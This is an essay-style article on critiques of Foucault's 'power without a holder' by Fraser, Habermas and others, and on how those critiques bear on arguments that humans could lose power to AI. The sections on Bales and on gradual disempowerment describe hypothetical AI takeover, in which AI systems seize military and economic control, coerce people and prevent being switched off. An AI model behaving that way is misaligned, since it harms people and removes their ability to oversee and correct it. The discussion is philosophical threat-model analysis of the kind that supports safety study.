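# Normative critiques of theories of power without a holder, and their use in judging AI harms

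## Power without a holder, and what it means for humans to lose power to AI

In theories of power without a holder, a group of theories in social and political philosophy, power works through practices, institutions and bodies of knowledge, and no person or group possesses it or directs it as a whole. The French philosopher and historian Michel Foucault (1926–1984) gave the best-known version in *Discipline and Punish* (1975), a history of the prison, and the first volume of *The History of Sexuality* (1976). He called his method genealogy, a critical history of how present practices, and the truths attached to them, came about. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michel Foucault*, the purpose of genealogy is to diagnose the present by questioning what people take to be self-evident.

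Critics argue that a theory of power without a holder cannot explain what is wrong with power, that no evidence could count against it, and that it leaves nobody to blame. The dispute now bears on artificial intelligence, because some researchers in that field argue that people could lose their influence over economies, cultures and states even if nobody, human or machine, sets out to take it. If they are right, it matters a good deal whether such a theory can condemn anything.

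### Foucault's propositions

Foucault argued against a picture of power that he traced to monarchy and its legal theorists. In that picture, a sovereign lays down the law, power consists in forbidding, and subjects either obey or break the rule. He wanted an account of "power without the king". He accepted that states, laws and ruling groups exist, but he called them the terminal forms that power takes and wanted an explanation that ends with them instead of starting from them.

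In the chapter "Method" in *The History of Sexuality*, Foucault argues that people exercise power from countless points, in unequal and shifting relations, and that it is not a thing anyone acquires, seizes, shares or lets slip. These power relations arise inside economic, sexual and scientific relations, out of the inequalities there, and help to keep those inequalities going. He had made a similar point about class in *Discipline and Punish*. He accepts that there is a dominant class, but describes its power as "the overall effect of its strategic positions" rather than a privilege it owns, and adds that the dominated themselves sometimes extend this effect.

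Foucault also argues that power "comes from below". In his account, relations of force in workplaces, families, small groups and institutions come first in the order of explanation, and these many small confrontations produce and sustain the large dominations that run through a whole society. This does not mean that the weak rule the strong. Local tactics and an overall strategy support each other but differ in form, so the small relations are not miniature copies of the state.

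Foucault also insisted that power produces things, and told his readers to stop describing it only as excluding, repressing or censoring. Training and examination shape what people do and produce knowledge about those people, such as a record, a level or a diagnosis. He combined power and knowledge into one term, "power-knowledge", because he thought that every relation of power brings a field of knowledge with it and that all knowledge presupposes relations of power.

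Foucault's oddest proposition is that power relations are "both intentional and nonsubjective". At the local level, people have aims and often state them frankly. Their tactics connect with other people's tactics, prompt new ones, and rely on conditions that none of them created. Together the tactics form a system that nobody designed, but whose logic a historian can work out afterwards. Foucault advises against looking for a headquarters, because the whole network isn't directed by the governing caste, the groups that control the state, or the people who make the biggest economic decisions.

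The local half of this is easy to accept. The word "aims" is harder to accept when it applies to the whole, because an aim normally belongs to somebody. Foucault may mean only that an unplanned result can look as if someone had planned it, or he may mean, more boldly, that some strategies really have no strategist. His text allows both readings, and how strong a critic's case against him looks depends on which one the critic picks.

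Foucault also holds that wherever there is power there is resistance, and that resistance is always part of the power relation, which includes opponents, targets and points of leverage. He advises analysts to trace how relations between groups such as doctors and patients, or men and women, change, rather than ask who has the power and who lacks it. He offers this as a caution, not a strict rule of method, but an investigator who follows it has given up looking for a culprit before the inquiry starts.

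### The Panopticon

Foucault's best-known illustration is the Panopticon, an "inspection-house" designed by the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century. The "Panopticism" chapter of *Discipline and Punish* explains how it would work. Cells form a ring around a central tower. Each cell has one window in the outer wall and another facing the tower, so that light from behind shows the inmate's outline to a supervisor in the tower. Side walls keep the inmates from seeing or talking to one another. Blinds, partitions and zig-zag openings in place of doors hide the supervisor. An inmate can always see the tower but never knows whether anyone in it is watching him, in keeping with Bentham's principle that power should be visible and unverifiable.

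Because the inmate may be under observation at any moment, he behaves as though he always were. He supervises himself, so the actual watching hardly matters. It also does not matter who sits in the tower. If the director is away, his family, friends, visitors or servants can take over, whether out of curiosity, malice or a philosopher's interest in human nature. An inspector who arrives unannounced can also judge at a glance how the director runs the place. Bentham meant to let the public in as well, and the promise was that this openness would keep the extra power from turning into tyranny.

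The building also lets supervisors learn about the people in it. They can compare how long different workers take over a task and calculate their wages, assess the aptitudes of schoolchildren who cannot copy from each other, or follow each patient's symptoms without contagion confusing the observations. Foucault calls it a laboratory of power. The plan suits hospitals, workshops and schools as well as prisons, and it is meant to do much more than subdue people. Bentham promised that it would make inmates healthier, invigorate industry and spread instruction.

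The Panopticon has limits as evidence. Foucault himself describes it as the diagram of a mechanism in its ideal form, with friction and resistance left out, so it shows how such a power could work but not that any prison worked that way. It illustrates very well his proposition that the person in the tower is replaceable, but it is a poor illustration of a strategy that nobody invented, because Bentham invented it and wrote a preface listing its benefits. The example of a strategy without an author is in Foucault's wider history, in which armies, schools, hospitals and charities each took up surveillance for their own purposes and a "disciplinary society" resulted.

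Besides, a replaceable watcher is still a watcher, and almost anyone except the inmates can take that place in the tower. "Power without a holder" can thus mean either a commanding position whose occupant makes no difference or a network with no commanding position. An argument that holds for one may fail for the other. In the first case, reformers at least know which position to abolish.

### Power-over and power-to

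The word "power" also covers two different abilities, and many arguments about AI go wrong by confusing them. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales 2024) draws the distinction from earlier political theory. Power-over is the ability to get others to do what they otherwise would not, while power-to is the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions oneself. Power-over need not be objectionable. In an example Bales borrows from the philosopher Amy Allen, an honourable basketball coach decides how the team trains and who plays where, but does so with the players' consent and for their good. It would be odd to say that the coach disempowers them.

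Bales shows that the argument that humans will lose power because AI systems will gain it equivocates on "power". The argument assumes that whenever one party gains power, another loses it. This is true of illegitimate power-over, where one party's mastery is the other's subjection. (Bales at one point says it of power-over in general, but the coach is a counterexample.) The usual reasons for expecting AI systems to gain power concern power-to. Money, resources and technology help with almost any goal, so a system with almost any goal has a reason to acquire them. But one party can gain power-to without anyone else losing it. A researcher who finds a cure for cancer grows rich, and the patients get their health back. Repairing the argument would require showing that AI systems will come to rule over people illegitimately, or that the way they gain and use power-to will deprive people of theirs.

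In Foucault's account, workshop discipline makes workers faster and more skilled, but also easier to control. The same discipline can therefore increase both the workers' power-to and somebody else's power-over them. Knowing that an arrangement increases either kind of power is not enough to decide whether to approve of it.

Reaching that verdict is a separate task for a theory of power. A theory may describe how people come to act as they do. It may evaluate arrangements as better or worse, which requires a normative standard, a principle or value to judge them by. It may also assign responsibility by identifying who brought an arrangement about, or who ought to answer for it or put it right. Success at one of these tasks does not guarantee success at the others. A reader of Bentham can know exactly how the tower works and have no view on whether to build it. Someone else may think the result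 is an outrage but find nobody to blame, if it developed piecemeal.

Foucault's two books describe how power works but state no principle for telling acceptable power from unacceptable, although their vocabulary is hardly neutral (he calls the Panopticon a cruel cage and writes of subjection throughout). He later distinguished power from domination, and his defenders emphasize that distinction. His advice not to ask who has the power makes it even harder to assign responsibility.

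### Losing influence when nobody takes it

Of the arguments about AI, *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, January 2025) comes closest to describing power without a holder. It argues that humans could lose their influence through a series of small, individually sensible changes, "without any coordinated power-seeking". Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead include a moment when a capable system outmanoeuvres its makers, or a malicious group misuses one, to seize power.

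They begin from the claim that economies, cultures and states now serve human preferences fairly well, though not automatically. People keep these systems in line deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and also without meaning to, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought. In their example, a customer can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas do their jobs, mostly out of self-interest, and because the customer has money, earned mainly by doing useful work. The economy thus depends on people as both buyers and workers. In the United States, consumer spending makes up around 70% of GDP, and the share that pays for labour has stayed near 60% for more than a century.

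If AI systems do the work more cheaply, wages stop being the main way money reaches people, and strikes lose their force because the employer has a substitute ready. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care whether its citizens feel represented. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities holding them used to die out with those communities, but such ideas could survive if machines can carry them instead. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.

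The systems also affect one another. Companies that profit from replacing people will spend some of the proceeds on influencing the state and public opinion, which makes it harder for citizens to use the state to protect their place in the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call the end point disempowerment, in which humans cannot meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes and, in the worst case, cannot secure their own survival. This can happen without anyone having bad intentions. A firm that keeps strict human oversight loses business to one that does not, so managers who would rather keep people in charge must either loosen oversight or lose their market.

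The weakest part of the argument is the link between dependence and good treatment. Kulveit and colleagues support it with historical evidence that states extended schooling and political rights when they needed taxpayers, soldiers and educated workers. They cite South Korea and Taiwan as autocracies where such investment helped democracy develop. But they concede that the effect is hard to see because nobody has ever observed its absence. Every society on record has needed its people, so the forecast is as hard to confirm from history as it is to refute. A sceptic can also object that a vote still counts after the voter loses a job, and that redistribution could replace wages. Kulveit and colleagues' reply to the first objection rests on the claim that pressure in one system spreads to the others. On the second, they allow for redistribution but say that it would have to be on an unprecedented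 scale.

This resembles Foucault's "intentional and nonsubjective" strategies, because each local decision has an author and a reason but the combined result has neither. However, Foucault denied that power is something one can let slip, so in his sense of the word humanity has no stock of power to lose. In this scenario, people lose power-to. A deeper difference concerns usefulness. Discipline is a way of training and watching useful people to get more out of them, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear a world in which humans are no longer useful and nobody has much reason to train or watch them. People would also lose their means of resistance, since a strike or a boycott works only against someone who needs the strikers or the customers. Foucault thought that power relations depend on resistance. If so, people with no leverage left might no longer be in a power relation, which is a strange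 conclusion to reach about people who are completely powerless.

Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "aligned" to whole societies as well as to machines. In their first footnote they define a system as aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want, and add that they do not intend to argue whether present systems are ethical or just. This is a reasonable limit on scope, since an engineer can show that a dam will fail without first settling whether anyone should have built it. But although Kulveit and colleagues do not judge present systems, they do judge the outcome, which they call an existential catastrophe. They regard even a milder version, in which people stay comfortable and lose only their relative influence, as an enormous loss of human potential. Their measure of alignment is also less firm than it looks, because they grant in another footnote that what people want is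 largely a product of their culture, one of the systems that AI would be changing.

### Three forms of disempowerment

Bales divides "disempowerment", a broad word for all this, into three categories. He writes about AI takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, but his categories apply more widely.

Bales uses "domination" to mean illegitimate power-over. AI systems that gained control of military and economic systems might force people to work for them, or subdue people so that nobody could switch the AI systems off. Some philosophers count the mere ability to do such things as domination, even if it is never used. On that view, an inmate of the Panopticon is dominated even when the tower is empty. Bales focuses on cases where AI systems use the ability.

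Incapacitation is the loss of power-to in ordinary life, especially of the capacity to build a flourishing life. If AI systems took over so much land and raw material that people could no longer get food and shelter, those people would be incapacitated even if no one gave them orders.

Humanity as a species would be disenfranchised if AI systems, rather than people, determined how civilisation develops. Rule by a single human tyrant would not count, because a human would still be deciding. People could be well fed and still be disenfranchised if their choices made no difference to the future.

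Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement can occur separately, and only domination requires a holder. Bales defines it as a relation in which one party has illegitimate power over another, while the other two forms describe only the condition of those who lose out. He mentions in his notes that many AI systems with modest goals might together cause incapacitation or disenfranchisement without aiming at either, but he sets this possibility aside as too complex for his paper. Kulveit and colleagues take up nearly the same case. Bales also observes that highly capable systems would have little reason to rule people, since they would gain little from human labour and human anger would pose little threat to them. Domination may therefore be the least apt of the three descriptions for a world in which humans are not needed.

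Bales mostly sets aside whether any of this is bad. The answer depends on the case, and he notes that a cruel dictator losing control of a society is different from a democracy losing it. Still, some of his terms are evaluative. Calling power-over illegitimate, or a life flourishing, requires some standard, and Bales says openly that he uses "thick" concepts, which describe and judge at once. He stays largely neutral on what makes power illegitimate, though he suggests that it plausibly has to do with whether those who have it can ignore the interests of those under it.

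Kulveit and colleagues leave open whether the systems that people now influence are just, and Bales leaves open whether losing influence is always regrettable. The political philosopher Nancy Fraser found a similar gap in Foucault. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she argues that he cannot explain why anyone ought to resist domination until he introduces norms he can justify. If humans lose power to AI and nobody has taken it from them, what standard makes that a harm rather than just a change in how the world runs?

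## Why a critique of power seems to need a standard of right

Fraser (1981), in *Foucault on Modern Power*, put a version of this question to Foucault while he was still publishing. A sympathetic critic, she thought he had discovered something politically important about modern power, but that the method he used to discover it had also caused his difficulty over norms.

The history she credits Foucault with begins in the late eighteenth century. Obscure doctors, wardens and schoolmasters were among the first who had to manage large numbers of people at close quarters, and they developed techniques that states later adopted. As in the Panopticon, they watched people who could not watch them back. Foucault thought psychoanalysis worked similarly, since the patient talks and a silent expert decides what the talk means. This kind of power takes fewer resources than soldiers and public executions.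 It operates continuously, and it grows with use because it puts the people it acts on to work.

Each of these findings, if true, counts against a familiar political programme. If power produces desires as well as forbidding them, a movement that only lifts prohibitions will miss most of it. If power works through everyday practices, capturing the state or the economy will leave much of it in place. If it holds people through their habits more than their beliefs, correcting their beliefs won't free them. Fraser concludes that Foucault gave good grounds for treating schools, families, medicine and sexuality as political matters. But these conclusions are about means. Someone who already wants to dismantle modern power can use them to decide where to start, but Fraser points out that nothing so far explains why anyone should want to dismantle it.

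### Suspending the question of legitimacy

Foucault got these results by leaving out a question that political theorists usually ask first, whether power is legitimate. In the liberal picture, subjects' rights limit a sovereign's power over them, and power that crosses the limit is illegitimate. Foucault declined to sort power in this way and looked only at how it operates. Fraser calls this "bracketing", the philosophical term for deliberately setting a question aside. Foucault also bracketed the question of truth, describing how institutions produce knowledge without asking whether that knowledge was sound.

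He never made clear whether he was setting aside only liberal norms or all norms. He also never made clear whether he did this as a temporary device or because he believed that no norm can hold across different regimes of power and knowledge. The temporary device would be harmless. A historian, for example, can explain how slave traders kept their accounts and leave the moral judgement for another chapter.

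The difficulty is that Foucault judges what he describes, through his arguments as well as his choice of words. He argues that talk of rights and talk of liberation from repression both help to conceal domination. Fraser grants that if power has no single source, the liberal picture doesn't fit it. That would make the picture inaccurate, but saying that it conceals domination is a further accusation, which needs a sense of "domination" that doesn't come from the liberal picture.

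### Why resist?

Fraser tries to read Foucault as consistent by supposing that he suspended every norm and used "domination" as a term of strategy. In interviews, he claimed to have replaced the language of right with the language of war. A military historian can write that an army dominated a valley without approving of the army. Fraser objects that military analysts can usually say who is fighting whom, which Foucault refuses to do. She also objects that describing a battle gives nobody a reason to join it. Foucault calls for resistance, but she argues that the language of war doesn't explain why struggle is preferable to submission.

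The complaint about sides is the weaker of the two, since a strategist can describe a civil war in which alliances shift every week. The complaint about reasons is much harder to answer. A defender might rightly say that prisoners need no argument for wanting to get out, and that a good map of the prison helps them, but the map gives a warden or a bystander no reason to take the prisoners' side.

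Fraser allows that Foucault may have suspended only the liberal norms and relied on new ones that he left unstated, but she finds no clue in his writings to what these might be. He did extend the word "domination" to cover non-violent drill that produces normal, skilled and conforming people, but this doesn't explain what is wrong with such drill. When Fraser asks what is wrong with it, the answers seem to depend on rights and limits again. She made this argument from absence in 1981, and Foucault said more about domination before he died. In *A minimum of domination*, Freyenhagen (2026) answers her by pointing to an aim he thinks is plain in Foucault's work, which is to keep domination to a minimum.

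Or perhaps Foucault never gave up the liberal norms. Karl Marx argued that the exchange of labour for wages is coercive and unequal, though it is supposed to be free and equal. His criticism relies on the same norms of freedom and reciprocity that employers appeal to. Foucault could be criticising the social sciences in the same way, by showing that they involve coercion although they are presented as neutral. Asked what is wrong with the society in *Discipline and Punish*, most readers will draw on Immanuel Kant's ideas and say that it violates people's dignity and autonomy by treating them merely as things to manipulate. Fraser finds it plausible that Foucault relied on liberal norms, though she is sure that he would have rejected this reading. It would also mean that he contradicted himself, because he treats those norms as simply an instrument of domination.

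That contradiction depends on the word "simply". Someone can consistently believe both that talk of rights often disguises discipline and that people have rights. Fraser says only that Foucault *tends* to treat the liberal norms as a mere instrument, which is too weak to support the "outright contradiction" she finds. Her explanation of how he got into difficulty is better than the charge. She thinks he expected to remove liberal morality from his work by avoiding the words "legitimate" and "illegitimate". But ordinary descriptions also express judgements, so a writer who avoids "unjust" but writes "subjugated" is still judging.

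### One word for many things

Fraser traces part of the trouble to the word "power". Foucault thinks that power is productive and that no culture could do without it, so he infers that nobody can object to a way of life merely because it involves power. Fraser thinks this view amounts to some modest claims about rules. Social practices have rules, and these enable people to do things only because they also constrain them. People can communicate, for example, only if some ways of talking are ruled out. Such constraints give people power-to, and nobody has reason to abolish them.

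But Foucault also uses "power" for extracting information from people under pressure and for making them the targets of policies they had no part in, and it isn't obvious that a society must have these practices. His inference from "power is everywhere" to "power is neutral" therefore works for the rules of speech but fails for coercion. Social theorists who follow the sociologist Max Weber distinguish authority, force, violence, domination and legitimation, and Fraser complains that Foucault writes as if he had never heard of these distinctions. They matter because "power" describes situations that call for different responses. For example, one patient takes a doctor's advice, orderlies hold another down, and a third has learned to report her own lapses to the ward every hour.

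Fraser argues that without finer distinctions, Foucault wavers between a concept of power that lets him condemn nothing in modern society and a rhetoric that condemns all of it. A defender could say that using the word "power" broadly is useful in research, because it lets a historian notice that a school resembles a prison before deciding whether the resemblance matters. This is a fair defence of the broad use for finding such resemblances, but it doesn't help anyone decide what to do about them.

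### Grounds for rejecting humanism

Fraser returned to the subject in 1985 in *Michel Foucault: A "Young Conservative"?*, reprinted in Hekman's (1996) collection *Feminist Interpretations of Michel Foucault*. The phrase "young conservative" comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who had compared Foucault to the radical anti-modern intellectuals of interwar Germany. Habermas accused Foucault of rejecting modernity wholesale while secretly relying on its values, a charge known as cryptonormativism.

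Fraser thought this was too blunt, because Foucault's target may have been humanism rather than modernity. Foucault used "humanism" to mean the project of making people autonomous subjects who master whatever in history, society or themselves would otherwise determine them. He thought the project defeated itself, since it treated people both as free subjects and as objects for science to predict and control. Someone could reject humanism because its philosophical foundations are unsound, it no longer works as a political strategy, or its ideal is bad in itself. Foucault did not separate these grounds, and his interpreters chose between them.

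On the conceptual reading, which Fraser finds in the philosopher David Hoy, Foucault rejects the foundations of values such as freedom and dignity but keeps something close to the values themselves. He denies that they rest on a timeless human nature, yet continues to condemn practices that violate them. Fraser thinks this is a respectable project, and that Habermas himself pursued a moderate version of it. But someone who rejects one justification for a value should offer another, or give a reason to think that values don't need any. Foucault hinted that they don't, without arguing for it.

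The strategic reading is about what humanism can still achieve. Humanists developed the language of rights against absolute monarchs, judicial torture and public executions, and it gives much less protection against a psychiatric social worker. Foucault's evidence is that eighteenth-century reformers wanted to replace torture with punishments that reached the criminal's mind, and the result was a technology of conditioning. Fraser replies that this is a single case, more than a century old, and that the reformers were unclear about whether the mind is a capacity to reason and choose, which would call for persuading the criminal, or a container of associations that they could rearrange. Only the second idea leads to conditioning, so the history discredits something closer to utilitarianism and does not discredit Kant's ideal of autonomy. She concedes that nobody can talk with a prisoner as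 an equal, but takes this as an argument against the inequality. She also points out that a reformed prison is still better than a death camp, and that appeals to rights keep their force where such abuses exist.

### The fully disciplined society

The normative reading, which Fraser takes from Hubert Dreyfus and Paul Rabinow's book on Foucault, is the most radical. It holds that autonomy is itself a form of domination, so even perfect autonomy would not make people free. Fraser tests this with a thought experiment about a "fully panopticized" society, in which discipline has succeeded completely. People have absorbed its norms so fully that nobody experiences them as coming from outside. Everyone watches and corrects themselves, so wardens, confessors and psychoanalysts are no longer needed. No class dominates another. People deal with each other in what Habermas calls an ideal speech situation,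 where everyone has the same right and power to question the prevailing norms.

It is hard to say what is wrong with this society. On the conceptual reading, Foucault keeps the values of humanism, which the society satisfies by stipulation, so a critic could object to how it came about but not to what it is now. On the strategic reading, humanism fails as a strategy, so a critic must name a goal that it fails to achieve. If that goal is freedom from hierarchical power, the society's members already have it. The society would also do well on the measure that Kulveit and colleagues use for AI's effects, which is how far a system satisfies what humans want. Only the normative reading allows an objection to autonomy itself, but a critic who makes it must then describe a better kind of freedom that the members lack.

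Fraser says a follower of Habermas could respond that the society's autonomy is fake, because people who spy on themselves are still under surveillance. She doubts this objection works, because the ideal speech situation was supposed to be the test for real autonomy, and the society passes it. He would do better to accept the society and say that if this is discipline, he is in favour of it. The society sounds frightening because Foucault presents it as the outcome of centuries of coercion, which invites the genetic fallacy of judging a thing by its origins. The same society could be described as one where people have learned to examine their needs together and change them.

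A Foucauldian might answer that the society is "normalising", meaning that it makes people conform. But Fraser thinks this complaint appeals to authenticity, which is another version of autonomy. Foucault sometimes suggested that protest in the name of bodies and their pleasures might work better, but he didn't develop the idea. Fraser concludes that, as a matter of moral philosophy, his readers must choose between an ethics they know and "an unknown *x*", and that they should keep the one they know until somebody says what *x* is.

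Fraser did not think this settled everything. Habermas feared a different world, in which people go along with authority out of private calculation and no longer ask for reasons. Which of the two worlds to fear more depends partly on facts about present societies and partly on how people understand their own history. Feminist philosophers were then debating whether autonomy is a masculine ideal, and Fraser allowed that their conclusions might change Habermas's standard too.

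### Freedom as self-transformation

In *Foucault, Normativity, and Freedom*, Mascaretti (2019) tries to supply a standard for Foucault's critique of power. He argues that Foucault's later work contains a conception of freedom as self-transformation, the practice of becoming different from who one is. He contrasts this with Kantian autonomy, which he describes as choosing rationally and without interference among options that a framework already provides. Self-transformation includes creating new options. Foucault's example was the gay movement, which he wanted to create new relationships and ways of living instead of fitting into existing ones.

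By this standard, the members of the disciplined society are not free to stop being the kind of self-governing subjects their society has made them. Mascaretti relies on Foucault's late definition of domination, in which power relations that were once open to change have become fixed. He admits that domination usually also involves one party holding power over another, which is absent here, but argues that rigidity is its distinctive feature. He quotes Foucault's remark that a system of constraints becomes intolerable when the people it affects have no means of modifying it.

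This is the strongest direct reply to Fraser. Rigidity can be a fault even in a society without coercion, hierarchy or unhappiness, and because it is a present condition, criticizing it doesn't commit the genetic fallacy. But the reply works only if her society is rigid. If its members can question and change their norms, it isn't, and the complaint doesn't apply. If the norms are so ingrained that nobody thinks to question them, the society is rigid, but then its members have no real power to question, and a follower of Habermas could also object to that on humanist grounds.

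A defender needs an intermediate case to show that the two standards differ. Suppose that people can revise any particular norm by arguing about it, but cannot stop being people who justify themselves by argument. A believer in self-transformation would object to this, but a follower of Habermas would not. Mascaretti comes close to this case when he says that the society would present the humanist form of freedom as a universal model for every kind of freedom. Someone might still reasonably ask why it is bad to be unable to stop giving reasons.

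A critique based on self-transformation has to explain why self-transformation is worth having. Mascaretti reports that Foucault refused to defend it with universal arguments. Mascaretti instead appeals to the Enlightenment habit of criticising one's own age, and takes Foucault's life and work as an example whose authority comes from the people who recognise it. An example can show that it is possible to live by a standard, but not that the standard is right, since fanatics also live by their standards. Mascaretti concedes other gaps. In a 1979 statement on the Iranian revolution, Foucault said that one should be intransigent when power violates "the universal", which seems to conflict with his scepticism about universals. Self-transformation also gives people no basis for choosing between rival responses to a danger. By Foucault's own account, they might respond to the problem of prisons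 with revolt, reform or demolition.

### From condemnation to principle

Mascaretti answers Fraser by supplying a standard, and so he accepts that Foucault needed one. Whether Foucault did depends on what Fraser was asking for, which changes during her 1981 essay. She first says that he needs "normative notions of some kind" to explain why people ought to resist. By the end, she says he needs criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable forms of power. The first demand seems hard to refuse, because anyone who says that people ought to resist is already using some notion of what is good or what people are owed. The second demand is much stronger. Someone who watches a guard humiliate a prisoner can see that it is wrong without being able to state a principle that covers every case of humiliation.

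Kolodny (1996), in *The ethics of cryptonormativism*, defends Foucault on this point by interpreting him as more sceptical, in his later work, of theory than of norms. On this reading, Foucault thought moral theory was fragile because its practical effect depends on a person's character, which no theory can capture. Han-Pile, in *Foucault, Normativity and Critique as a Practice of the Self*, separates questions about how a practice became possible from questions about whether it is permissible. According to Mascaretti, she holds that people answer the second kind of question with an ethical sensitivity they acquire from their culture, which removes the need for a justification.

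Both replies weaken the demand for criteria, and both have trouble with the disciplined society. Discipline has shaped its members' characters and sensitivities most thoroughly, so a member who consulted hers would probably find nothing wrong. Foucault's genealogies are supposed to make readers suspicious of what seems self-evident to them, so it is strange for his defenders to leave a trained moral sense unquestioned. Mascaretti, drawing on the philosopher Johanna Oksala, makes a different objection: a person may be able to live ethically without stating her ideals, but a political movement needs goals that its members can communicate and share.

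Hekman, in her introduction to the collection, challenges the distinction between describing and prescribing, which the whole argument relies on. She holds that Foucault deliberately blurs it, and that his discoveries about dispersed power themselves determine the kind of politics he supports. Fraser could accept half of this, since she also thinks description is full of judgement. But if a description contains a judgement, a reader has all the more reason to ask what the judgement is and whether to share it. Two readers of *Discipline and Punish* who disagree about that need a reason that one could give the other.

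## Whether the critique of truth as power undermines itself

Giving someone a reason means claiming that something is true or right. Habermas (1987; German original 1985) argued in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* that Foucault had left himself no basis for making such claims. Fraser had asked by what standard Foucault condemned modern power. Habermas also asked why anyone should believe Foucault's histories if power shapes all knowledge.

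Habermas traced the problem to three reductions in Foucault's method. On his reading, a genealogist explains from outside why people's words made sense at the time, without trying to understand what they meant. The genealogist also studies claims to truth only for their effects on power, and replaces questions about what ought to happen with descriptions of what does happen. In *The Genealogical Writing of History*, an article version of the argument, Habermas (1986) held that these reductions break down once Foucault has to explain what he himself is doing. He argued that Foucault's history then depends on Foucault's own standpoint (presentism), has no better claim to truth than the sciences it attacks (relativism), and relies on values Foucault never defends (cryptonormativism).

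### The historian's standpoint

Habermas illustrated the genealogist's approach with an example from the historian Paul Veyne, a friend of Foucault's. The usual explanation for why Rome's rulers banned gladiatorial combat is that Christianity had made them more humane. A genealogist would say instead that one form of rule had replaced another. Emperors who had treated the people as a flock to shelter now treated them as children to educate, and children should not watch bloodshed. On this view, what Romans said for or against the games matters only as a sign of how their rulers ruled.

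Habermas objected that no historian can describe practices of power without a standpoint. A historian can identify these practices only by comparing them with one another, and his own situation influences which comparisons he makes. Whether he writes about madness, punishment or sexuality, Foucault divides the past into periods by their contrast with the disciplinary society he thinks he lives in. Foucault had noticed the problem in *The Archaeology of Knowledge* (1969), where he wrote that his discourse was "avoiding the ground on which it could find support", but he did not resolve it.

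Stated this way, the charge of presentism is true of almost every historian and does little damage. A historian's interests determine the questions, but the historian can still find unwelcome answers in the archive. Presentism is a fault in someone who claims to have no standpoint, or whose standpoint has made them miss something. Habermas thought Foucault had missed something important. When *Discipline and Punish* reaches the modern period, it drops criminal law and procedure, where accused people had gained real protections, so the history of punishment becomes a story of tightening control. This criticism is serious, but it concerns the contents of one book and other historians can check it, so it does not show that genealogy undermines itself.

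### How the contradiction arises

The charge of relativism is meant to show that the critique of truth as power undermines itself. As Habermas read him, Foucault held that the whole meaning of a truth claim lies in how it helps keep a particular discourse going. But Foucault's books are full of truth claims, so the theory applies to them as well.

Philosophers call this a performative contradiction, a conflict between what people say and what they must take for granted in order to say it. Someone who says aloud "I am not speaking" commits one. For a case closer to Foucault, suppose that a criminologist writes that some prisoners are delinquents by nature, and a genealogist replies that this claim merely served the prison's need to classify its inmates. The argument against the genealogist goes as follows:

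1. Every claim to truth is nothing more than an effect of power.
2. The genealogist's reply is a claim to truth.
3. So the genealogist's reply is nothing more than an effect of power.
4. But in offering it as a correction, the genealogist takes for granted that it is something more, namely a statement that people should accept on the evidence.

The contradiction arises only if the first premise includes both "every" and "nothing more than". If the genealogist says only that this criminologist's claims were nothing more than effects of power, the premise no longer covers his own reply. If he says that every claim, including his own, arises from relations of power, his reply can still be true. Similarly, a chemist may owe her job to a fight over funding and still correctly report the temperature at which a compound melts.

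Foucault probably did not hold the premise in full. He wrote that all knowledge presupposes relations of power, and that every society has a "regime of truth", meaning the kinds of discourse it accepts as true. These statements are universal, but neither reduces truth to power. He came closest to doing so in an essay on Friedrich Nietzsche, where he wrote that all knowledge rests on injustice and that nobody has a right to truth. Habermas quoted this passage but observed that Foucault talked this way only when interpreting Nietzsche, so it is hard to tell whether Foucault was speaking for himself.

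Habermas also reported that Foucault thought the experimental natural sciences had broken free of the practices they came from, mainly judicial inquiry. This counts against Habermas's own reading, because if Foucault thought a science could outgrow its origins in power, he did not believe the first premise. His targets were particular bodies of knowledge, such as psychiatry and criminology, and an attack limited to these does not refute itself.

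### The double use of "power"

According to Habermas, Foucault's general theory of power grew out of a narrower attack on the human sciences. In *The Order of Things* (1966), Foucault argued that thinkers since Kant had tried to make human beings both the foundation of all knowledge and one of its objects. That task is impossible, so the human sciences keep producing more knowledge in the attempt. In Habermas's account, Foucault later extended this "will to knowledge" to all societies and all discourses, and reinterpreted it as power.

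Habermas complained that Foucault moved between two uses of the word "power". In its empirical use, it refers to things a historian can find in archives, such as timetables and case files, which help to explain how criminology arose and what effects it had. In its transcendental use (Kant's term for what makes knowledge possible), it refers to a condition without which there could be no science of human beings. An archive can show that one prison doctor slanted his reports to please the governor and that another did not, but it cannot show in the same way that knowledge of prisoners is impossible without power. That general thesis made findings about prisons look like an exposure of reason itself, although the findings could not establish the thesis.

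Habermas also thought that Foucault had reversed the real relation between truth and power. In the ordinary sense, power is a person's ability to act successfully on things, and success depends on true beliefs. A prison governor who wants to prevent escapes has to know which walls the inmates can climb. Foucault instead made truth depend on power, and in doing so detached power from any person who acts and judges. Habermas thought this concept of power without a holder was still taken from the idea of a person acting on objects, with the person removed. His objection is fair in the case of the prison walls, but discipline can also succeed through false beliefs. A doctor may wrongly call a prisoner incorrigible, and the prisoner may become incorrigible after years of being treated that way.

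Visker's *Habermas on Heidegger and Foucault* defended Foucault by reinterpreting the regime of truth. People in a field must take a statement seriously as a candidate before it can count as true or false there. The regime determines which statements are candidates, but not which of them are true. For example, a prison file may have a heading for whether an inmate is dangerous but none for whether his sentence was fair. Power may explain the choice of headings, but not whether the inmate is dangerous. Visker argued that power in this sense produces knowledge because it limits what people can say. If any statement could be a candidate, there would be no order within which to test a claim.

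This answers the performative contradiction, because it replaces the first premise with a weaker one. The genealogist's reply is a candidate for truth under the rules of historical scholarship, and it can be true there. Visker's reading is less helpful with the double use of "power". If "power" means the limits that any inquiry needs, nobody has a reason to oppose it, but people might reasonably oppose a limit that could be different, such as the missing heading. Visker conceded that Foucault sometimes confused the limits that knowledge needs with limits that merely happen to exist. Habermas was therefore right about the ambiguity, though Foucault's followers could remove it by using a different word for each meaning.

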